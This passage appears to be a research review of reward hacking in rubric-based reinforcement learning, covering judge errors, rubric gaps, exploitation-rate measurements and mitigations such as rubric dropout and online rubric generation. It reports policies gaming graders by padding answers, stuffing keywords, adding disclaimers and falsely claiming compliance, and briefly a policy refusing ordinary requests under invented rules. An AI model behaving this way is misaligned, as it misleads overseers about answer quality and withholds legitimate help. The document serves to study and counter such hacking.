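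Another useful test would be to have the judge regrade the saved answers using equally good references from a different writer. If answers from late in training lose many more points than early ones, the policy had been earning reward for sounding like the original writer. Researchers could also add a feature that doesn't affect answer quality, such as a fixed closing sentence, to most of the references and record how often the policy produces it, much as Wang and colleagues did with the biases they added in CHERRL.

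## Scoring well on a rubric without answering better

A rubric ties the judge's score to specific requirements, but training against one can still raise the score without improving the answers. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet (a judge error), or the answer may meet the criteria but be worse in some respect they don't cover (a rubric gap). A more careful judge would make fewer errors, but it would still give full marks to an answer that exploits a rubric gap, because those marks are correct under the rubric.

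### One prompt, two failures

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin and have had a sore throat and a fever for two days. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and combining it with ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. The rubric has four criteria, and the last has a negative weight because it describes a mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A, correct verdict | Answer A, lenient judge | Answer B, correct verdict |
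|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | not met | met | met |
| Suggests acetaminophen and gives a daily maximum | 3 | not met | met | met |
| Names two symptoms that need prompt medical care | 2 | met | met | met |
| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −1 | not met | not met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As in Gunjal and colleagues' explicit version, the reward is a weighted share of the criteria, but avoiding a mistake also earns its weight, with the minus sign ignored:

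reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of mistakes avoided) / total weight

Answer A tells the user to ask a pharmacist before combining the two drugs, lists acetaminophen as an alternative, and advises seeing a doctor for trouble breathing or swallowing. It doesn't mention bleeding or a maximum dose, so it deserves (2 + 1)/10, or 0.3. A lenient judge counts the pharmacist advice as a reference to bleeding and overlooks the missing dose, so it gives A full marks, a judge error of 0.7.

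Answer B meets every criterion but tells the user to stop taking warfarin until the fever passes, which could cause a stroke. No criterion covers that advice, so even a perfect judge must give B a reward of 1.0. A safe answer that left out only the daily maximum would get 0.7. If both were in the same GRPO group, the update would favor the dangerous one.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rubric gap, omitted criteria and underspecified ones. In its example of an omission, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. In its example of an underspecified criterion, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without saying what the definition must contain, so a wrong one passes. The judge has followed the rubric as written, though the result can look like a judge error.

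Experiments can separate judge errors from rubric gaps by changing one thing at a time. If a more reliable judge grades the same answers with the same rubric, its disagreements with the training judge point to judge errors. A rubric gap is the likely cause if reliable judges change their preference between answers when the rubric is removed.

### Measuring judge error during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The gold judge was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude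 Opus 4.6. A criterion counted toward the panel's score only if all three models marked it as met.

On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the majority rejected in 10.3% of its verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

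To follow judge errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before, and asked how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

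If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 40, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 10 of that weight, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes older credits so that it reflects what the policy has just learned.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
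| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rewards show the same difference. The training judge's score and the panel's score rose together with GPT-OSS-120B, but with GPT-4o-mini the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores in the same medical setting, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

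In a further check on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain.

The exploitation rate is harder to interpret than these scores because it can rise without any increase in undeserved credit. If the policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 points of undeserved credit between two early checkpoints, the rate is 40%. If it later runs out of real improvements and gains only 20 deserved points and another 40 undeserved ones, the rate is 67%. Verdicts on borderline answers also vary between checkpoints, and each change from "not met" to "met" counts as a new credit. The divergence between the training score and the panel's score is therefore more direct evidence of hacking.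 The exploitation rate is more useful for comparing judges and finding which criteria they get wrong.

The panel isn't a perfect standard either. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges against medical and science experts using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the models used to check it. Some of the credits counted against it may therefore have been correct. The researchers call their rates a lower bound because all three panel models must reject a credit, but that holds only if the three rarely make the same mistake. GPT-4o-mini agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge.

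### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and the researchers grouped the explanations into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In the warfarin example, the judge makes this error when it credits an answer that suggests acetaminophen but gives no daily maximum. In nearly all of these cases, a required element was missing altogether, and in a few, a list had too few items. The judge made these errors even though the grading prompt told it to return "met" only if the answer satisfied every part of the criterion.

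In another 34.6%, the judge treated unstated content as if the answer had stated it. For example, advice to ask a pharmacist before combining two drugs only implies some danger, but the judge credits the answer with naming the bleeding risk. This type also includes answers that make the right recommendation but leave out a reason or qualification that the criterion requires.

In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. For example, the claim might be that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone who takes warfarin, while the answer says only that ibuprofen "can interact with many medicines" or that it may upset the stomach.

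GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed between domains or during training. This suggests that the two judges make the same kinds of mistakes at different rates, so an answer that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the other. A trainer therefore may not be able to stop the policy's exploits from working by switching judges partway through. The stable mix also suggests that the policy doesn't need an unusual trick, such as the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because writing more text that is relevant but incomplete works on both judges.

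The rubrics could also explain the stable mix. Both judges used the same criteria, and a two-part criterion can lead any judge to make the same mistake. The categories are also broad, and models from a single family described and sorted all the cases. Under either explanation, the errors depend partly on how the criteria are worded, which a trainer can change.

Some judges' verdicts seem to depend surprisingly little on what a criterion means. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, reports a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in which a language model reversed the meaning of each criterion and the answer stayed the same. The judge kept its original verdict in 83.2% of cases for answers from Gemma and 67.8% for answers from LLaMA. These figures probably overstate the problem, since an answer can fail both versions of a criterion.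 For example, an answer that never mentions ibuprofen neither recommends it nor warns against it, so a perfect judge would mark both versions "not met".

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they place the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. Then they compute how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric in view:

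gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the answers were written with the rubric in view. Suppose that early in training the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.2, because the policy has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric. If the policy starts to exploit judge errors instead, its ordinary answers stop moving toward the ones it writes with the rubric, and the gap stops shrinking or widens again.

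This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The target was therefore much better than the policy's ordinary answers and did not deteriorate.

In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise during training will be correlated, so the similar timing of their peaks is more informative. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, both peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy and at step 200 for the 14B policy. For the 32B policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. The training judge's own score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no indication that training should stop. Stopping at the gap's peak lowered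 the panel score by at most 0.13% compared with the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%, a fairly small reduction, so ignoring the gap would not have done much harm in these runs.

The self-internalization gap cannot detect a rubric gap, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, this measure kept improving until the end of training and so gave no signal to stop, although judges without access to the rubric preferred the original model.

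### Better by the rubric, worse without it

That preference comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' second comparison. They took 500 medical prompts and had the three panel models compare the answers of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the original model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions, again without the rubrics:

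| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only in completeness. Its answers had also grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters on average.

The judging prompt without the rubric disfavored such answers. It listed conciseness as one of five dimensions and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate answer. It also rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, with the lowest rating for five or more, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. This seems to be much of what happened. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward including something, its answers to the same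 prompt contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated (−0.01). An extra false claim can still harm a patient, so the lower rating is defensible. But the 78.4% depends partly on these instructions, and no human graders compared the answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged longer answers. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what each asked the judge to check. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the answer to be free of errors or to avoid something undesirable. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead.

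During training, the weighted share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a disclaimer takes only a sentence and the same one suits nearly any medical question.

A rubric that rewards disclaimers can favor the less useful answer. In one example from *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5.2's answer scored 0.295 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on a rubric written by physicians. But one criterion in a generated rubric gave Gemini's answer credit for its explicit disclaimer and gave none to GPT-5.2's, which had concrete guidance about when to seek care. Adding criteria doesn't necessarily help. In another example, the generated rubric ranked two answers as the physicians did until a refinement step added criteria that reversed its ranking.

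### Does rewarding inclusion cause the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence on this point is correlational. For the same prompt, checkpoints that met more inclusion criteria also had longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting avoidance criteria was unrelated to length. But they never trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance of inclusion and avoidance criteria, so something else could have caused the longer answers, such as a general preference for length in the training judge. They also ran each configuration only once.

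Their results on HealthBench prompts don't settle the matter. When rated without a rubric, the trained model scored only 0.24 points below the original on these prompts, compared with 1.02 points below on the other medical prompts. The researchers connect the weaker effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoidance. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because these ratings didn't use them and the model never trained on them. A more likely reason is that the model's answers grew less on these prompts, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters.

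Causal evidence comes from a much simpler task. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each explanation cites features of the request, such as the user's role, and a program can compute exactly which features determined the decision. The full reward gave credit for citing relevant features and deducted it for citing irrelevant ones. A second reward dropped the penalty, much like a rubric that only rewards inclusion.

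All runs started from a model that scored 0.731 on the full measure. Two runs with the full reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The run without the penalty fell to 0.692, even though the reward it was trained on reached 0.974. In that run, the model went from citing 6.1 features per explanation to 7.4. In a repeat of the experiment with different software, leaving out the penalty again hurt performance, though less. Rewarding inclusion alone clearly caused padding in this task. A length penalty would not have prevented the padding, because the explanations got shorter, from an average of 70 words to 60.

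Medical answers differ from these explanations in many ways, and a program can't list every relevant fact about a patient. But the experiment makes Mahmoud and colleagues' account more plausible, because it shows that a policy can learn to pad its answers even when the reward contains no judge errors.

### Keyword stuffing

Keyword stuffing means adding terms that the judge associates with good answers without adding the content behind them. It can exploit a judge error or a gap in the rubric, depending on the criterion. A judge makes an error if it accepts the phrase "anticoagulant interaction" when the rubric requires an explanation of the bleeding risk. But if the rubric only requires the answer to mention anticoagulants, the phrase meets the criterion and the rubric is at fault.

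*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the clearest case, an agent in commercial use that checks contract clauses for violations and explains its findings. A judge compares each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the agent's prompt to improve it, and the system keeps a new version if the score doesn't fall. This is prompt optimization, not reinforcement learning, so the agent's weights never change.

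One of the rewritten prompts made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations. The test sets for this kind of task had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact percentages mean little, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance. In another case, the judge was too strict about wording and failed an explanation that agreed with the reviewer's, because an expected phrase was missing. Adding such phrases during optimization can therefore raise the score whether the judge overvalues them in bad explanations or requires them in good ones.

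Prompt optimization may find this kind of exploit faster than reinforcement learning. In Wahi's system, one model reads the failed cases with their verdicts and diagnoses what went wrong before another drafts the new prompt. A GRPO policy learns only from its scores, so it has to produce the right words by chance before training can reinforce them. It can still succeed, as policies did in two CHERRL runs where certain words earned a bonus. Wang and colleagues gave an agent only the training logs from those runs, without the separate bonus, and it placed the start of hacking within 16 steps of the onset they had measured. Keyword stuffing can thus be fairly easy to detect by comparing early and late answers.

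Policies can also include claims in their answers that they have met the criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained one policy with GRPO against Rubric-ARM, the judge whose verdicts barely depended on answer order in Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests. On an instruction-following test, the trained policy ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these endings claimed that the answer complied with the instructions. The untrained policy wrote 10 such endings, one of which claimed compliance. The trained policy still failed 63% of the instructions about capitalization, which a simple program could have checked. A policy trained against a different rubric judge, Rubric-RM, rarely made such claims and failed 34% of the capitalization instructions.

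In their study of self-praise, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether an ordinary grader would mark each criterion as met, and whether the answer still met it if text aimed at the grader was ignored. This design can expose claims of compliance, but it is less suited to detecting padding with relevant facts, because those facts may meet the criteria.

### Revising the judge's instructions

Wahi tried to reduce judge errors by improving the judge's instructions over six rounds. This work used a different judge, which rated the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and the revisions were not a response to the keyword stuffing. With the original instructions, the judge's rating exactly matched the reference label for 46.3% of repositories. The next four rounds made changes such as stricter definitions, limits on the score for certain defects, and extra verification steps, but agreement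 stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric achieves little, while constraining the form of the output works. The numbers are too small to support such a general conclusion. The judge agreed with the reference labels on 25 of the 54 repositories with the original instructions, 23 in the fifth round and 28 in the sixth, so the successful change gained five repositories over the previous round and three over the original. For 39 of the 54, the reference label came from a language model tuned to match human scores. The experiment also measured only accuracy on fixed examples, not whether the improvement would last.

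### Would a better judge solve the problem?

Mahmoud and colleagues' results partly support the view that rubric training needs only a better judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B removed most wrongly awarded credit and stopped the exploitation rate from rising. Overall quality, rated without a rubric, also fell less, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

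Arunkumar and colleagues found no measurable harm in one run that used Claude Haiku as the judge to identify which features an explanation cited. The policy reached 0.865 on the full measure, compared with an average of 0.871 for the two runs with the full reward. On fixed examples, this judge had ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time. But identifying cited features is much easier than judging medical advice, and the run lasted only 150 steps.

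On harder tasks, better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on grade-school math against judges that had no reference answer. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start generally accepted a smaller share of wrong answers by the end. The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, went from accepting 16% of one policy's wrong answers to 47% late in training, and from 22% of the other's to 54%. The other judges, including two of about the same size, ended up accepting between 76% and 99%. These judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

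Fine-tuning can make a judge better on ordinary answers but worse on the ones that training produces, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues found with a math judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* retested the fine-tuned judge and the original, and suggests a reason. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on fixed answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone bracket as a correct solution on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies that had been taught the same tricks exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

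Even a judge without these weaknesses would miss problems that the rubric doesn't cover. It would still give full marks to the answer that tells a patient to stop taking warfarin. In Mahmoud and colleagues' most favorable run, on science prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers in only 37.6% of comparisons when it judged overall quality without a rubric. A trainer could let the judge consider qualities that the rubric doesn't mention, since the panel models noticed the decline when they judged without one. But part of the reward would then depend on the judge's general impression again, which a policy can also learn to exploit. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did this by refusing ordinary requests under invented rules, which earned it high scores.

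## Changing the rubric to resist exploitation

A better judge still applies the rubric as written, including its gaps, so several research groups change the rubric instead. Their methods share the premise that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed list of criteria. Once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion, every later training step rewards it again, and if the criterion appears in many rubrics, the same trick earns reward on many prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on any topic by opening with a tidy bulleted summary.

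If exploits earn reward only because the criteria stay the same, varying the criteria should stop them. Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, is the most direct test of this idea. It keeps the same set of criteria and the same judge, and changes only which criteria count at each step.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout ignores a random fraction f of the criteria when it computes the reward:

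reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The mask mₖ is 1 for criteria that count and 0 for the rest. The method draws a new mask at every training step and always keeps at least three criteria.

All rollouts for a prompt share one mask, because their scores wouldn't be comparable otherwise. Suppose two identical answers meet criteria 1 and 2 but not criteria 3 and 4. If one answer's mask keeps the first two criteria and the other's keeps the last two, the answers score 1 and 0, and GRPO reinforces one and discourages the other. A shared mask also gives the whole group the same denominator, which cancels when GRPO standardizes the scores.

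Dropout makes the reward noisier, but on average it doesn't make a trick less rewarding relative to other ways of earning points. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies every criterion's expected contribution to a rollout's lead by the same factor, 1 − f. Suppose rollout A leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while rollout B leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. At f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but A's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while B's has a standard deviation of 1. Training should therefore progress more slowly toward answers that depend on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against self-praise that persuades the judge to pass every criterion, because the resulting lead is spread across many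 criteria, like B's.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. One science rubric for a question about dice has one criterion for a step-by-step order and another for numbered sections with headings. If dropout removes one, the other still rewards much the same behavior. When r criteria express the same requirement and each drops out independently with probability f, the whole requirement disappears with probability f^r. At f = 0.5, this probability is 25% for two copies and 12.5% for three. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears with probability f, or 50% in this example, however many copies there are.

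### What dropout changes over a long run

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

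The table shows the 8B runs. Wrong credits are the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the gold judge rejected. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain | Dropout | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
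| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The largest gain was 7.0 points, for science with 50% dropout. But all three science policies peaked near step 200, and by step 600 the gold score had fallen by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Varying the rubric through dropout removed only part of the exploitation. It made the decline smaller but didn't delay its start, and the training judge still wrongly credited almost 30% of the criteria.

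A trainer who can occasionally check the policy with a gold judge would gain more from stopping at the right time than from dropout. The science policy trained without dropout scored 67.5% at its peak, while the one trained with 50% dropout scored roughly 53% at step 600. Dropout is most useful when nobody knows where the peak is. Its advantage also lasted when Yang, Guo and colleagues extended the 8B runs, without dropout and with 50% dropout, to two full passes through the data.

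The policies' answers partly support the premise about stable targets. Without dropout, answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. Answers stayed more varied with dropout. The science gains were also largest on criteria that asked for comparisons, limitations or impact, which are hard to satisfy with a template.

The medical gains are less certain. Nearly every setting had only one run, but Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout. Its late gold score was 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the 3-point gain did not recur. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker second run. The first run beat both block-dropout runs in that setting.

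Dropping too many criteria may also hurt. In the 8B medical runs, gold scores late in training were higher with dropout rates from 20% to 50% than without dropout. At 60% they were slightly lower than without dropout, likely because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters in an answer.

### Penalizing known exploits

A trainer can add criteria aimed at a particular exploit instead of making every criterion less reliable. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a policy insert claims into its answers that could mislead the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". They added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no odd artifacts, such as long self-evaluations, and that its last sentence be complete.

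How well such a penalty works depends on how the reward combines the criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten ordinary criteria plus these two. An honest answer meets seven of the ten and both new ones, while self-praise would persuade the judge to pass all ten. If the reward is the share of criteria met, the honest answer scores 9/12, or 0.75. Adding self-praise fails one new criterion but still raises the score to 11/12, or 0.92. He, Li and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 to answers that met every criterion and 0 to all others, so an answer with self-praise gets 0 whenever the judge recognizes the self-praise.

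They report that the two criteria solved the problem in their experiments and that the artifacts returned when they removed the criteria, but they base this on reading answers and give no counts. They had also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which they say made it harder to exploit, so the criteria might work less well with an ordinary judge.

The main limit of this approach is that someone must notice the exploit first. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) credits *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) with identifying self-praise in phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant". Self-praise is easy to spot, unlike plausible but unnecessary facts that pad a medical answer. The judge must also recognize the exploit from its description, which gpt-oss-120b failed to do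 with the invented refusal rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Adding general requirements to a rubric doesn't seem to be enough. Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed set of general quality requirements to every human-written rubric. The trained policy's win rate rose from 52.4% to 53.8% on Arena-Hard but fell from 46.4% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval.

### Writing new criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues' own method, OnlineRubrics, looks for problems automatically. At each step, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, either the original model or the previous step's policy. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones and scores the rollouts with the combined rubric.

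For example, suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. The original rubric gives both full marks. Comparing the answers can reveal the difference and lead to a new criterion against irrelevant additions.

To motivate the method, Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the gap between the training gradient and the gradient of true quality is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion tightens this bound. But the proof assumes that the judge grades every criterion correctly and that the rubric contains only criteria that belong to true quality, so it doesn't cover the case where a new criterion is bad.

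They trained Qwen2.5-7B for three epochs. These are its win rates, with the AlpacaEval figures before and after an adjustment for answer length:

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

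OnlineRubrics beat the fixed rubrics in every column, but most of its AlpacaEval gain over the untrained model disappears after the length adjustment, even though some of the new criteria discouraged excessive listing. The policy also improved on new prompts scored with human-written rubrics. However, no gold judge checked for wrongly awarded credit as training continued, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new criteria reduced hacking.

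The choice of control model could matter in a longer run. If nearly every answer from the current policy contains an exploit, answers from the previous step will contain it too, so comparing the two won't reveal it. A comparison with the original model's answers still would. The two controls performed about equally well in these experiments, which may not have run long enough for a difference to appear.

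*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer together with the policy. Both use the same base model, each with its own added weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts: how widely it spreads the answers' scores, how much its criteria differ from one another, how closely it resembles an existing rubric for the prompt, and whether the policy can use it to revise its answers so that they score better on the existing rubric. Rewarding spread keeps the rubric useful as the policy improves, because GRPO can't learn from a rubric that every answer satisfies. But a wide spread alone doesn't show that a rubric is good. If half of the answers end with a summary,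 a rubric whose only criterion is a closing summary produces the widest possible spread.

In one version, Ding and colleagues removed the existing rubrics from the rubric writer's reward and had each new rubric score the revisions it had prompted. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after training on HealthBench. The first two columns give the share of available rubric points, and FollowBench measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in the prompt.

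| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| + fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| + EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| + EvoRubrics without existing rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

Without the existing rubrics, the policy still improved on HealthBench but got worse on both other tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that its rubric writer drifted toward safety, which the medical training data emphasize. They cite safety comparisons in which it picked the better answer 53.8% of the time, against 28.8% for the original Qwen3-4B. But this training started from a fine-tuned model that already scored 57.5%, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning. The policy's losses on the other two tests aren't clear evidence of drift either, because training on fixed rubrics caused similar losses.

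DeepSeek-V3.2 judged answers both in training and on the rubric-based tests, so part of the gains may come from answers it overrates. Each experiment was also run only once, for one epoch. When Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics in the same setting, the 4B policy scored only 8.0% on HealthBench Hard, and the 8B policy scored 37.7%, compared with 38.3% for fixed rubrics. The benefit Rezaei and colleagues found may therefore depend on details of their setup.

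### Keeping the rubric writer from drifting

A rubric writer that learns from the policy's answers can come to reward the policy's flaws. For instance, if most rollouts end with a disclaimer, the rubric writer may start to treat disclaimers as a sign of quality.

All of the safeguards tie new rubrics to old ones. OnlineRubrics keeps the human-written criteria in the reward and discards the added ones after each step, so bad criteria don't accumulate. *AMARIS* (2026) divides each rubric into a permanent anchor set and an adaptive set. Its instructions limit the total reward and tell the rubric writer to avoid drastic changes while training is going well and to record lessons from past exploits. EvoRubrics rewards similarity to the existing rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a research assistant that must support its claims with retrieved text.

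An anchor preserves the original requirements, but it doesn't test whether an added criterion is good. Keeping a rubric similar to an existing one can even preserve the existing rubric's gaps. A gold judge given neither the old nor the new criteria would be a better check on drift.

### Attacking rubrics before training

Researchers can find some gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. A good rubric should favor an honest answer that explains the problem. Each task has a certificate that lists the claims an answer may and may not make. The certificate is not shown to the model that writes the rubric.

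In one task, the user wants a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence contains no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An attacking model that followed this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

The full test repeats this procedure for each rubric writer. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximize the score, Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and the honest one, and Opus 5 checks whether the attack violates the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if the attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. On 150 tasks, the attack success rate was lowest for rubrics written by Opus 5, at 8%, and highest for those written by GPT-5.4-mini, at 26%.

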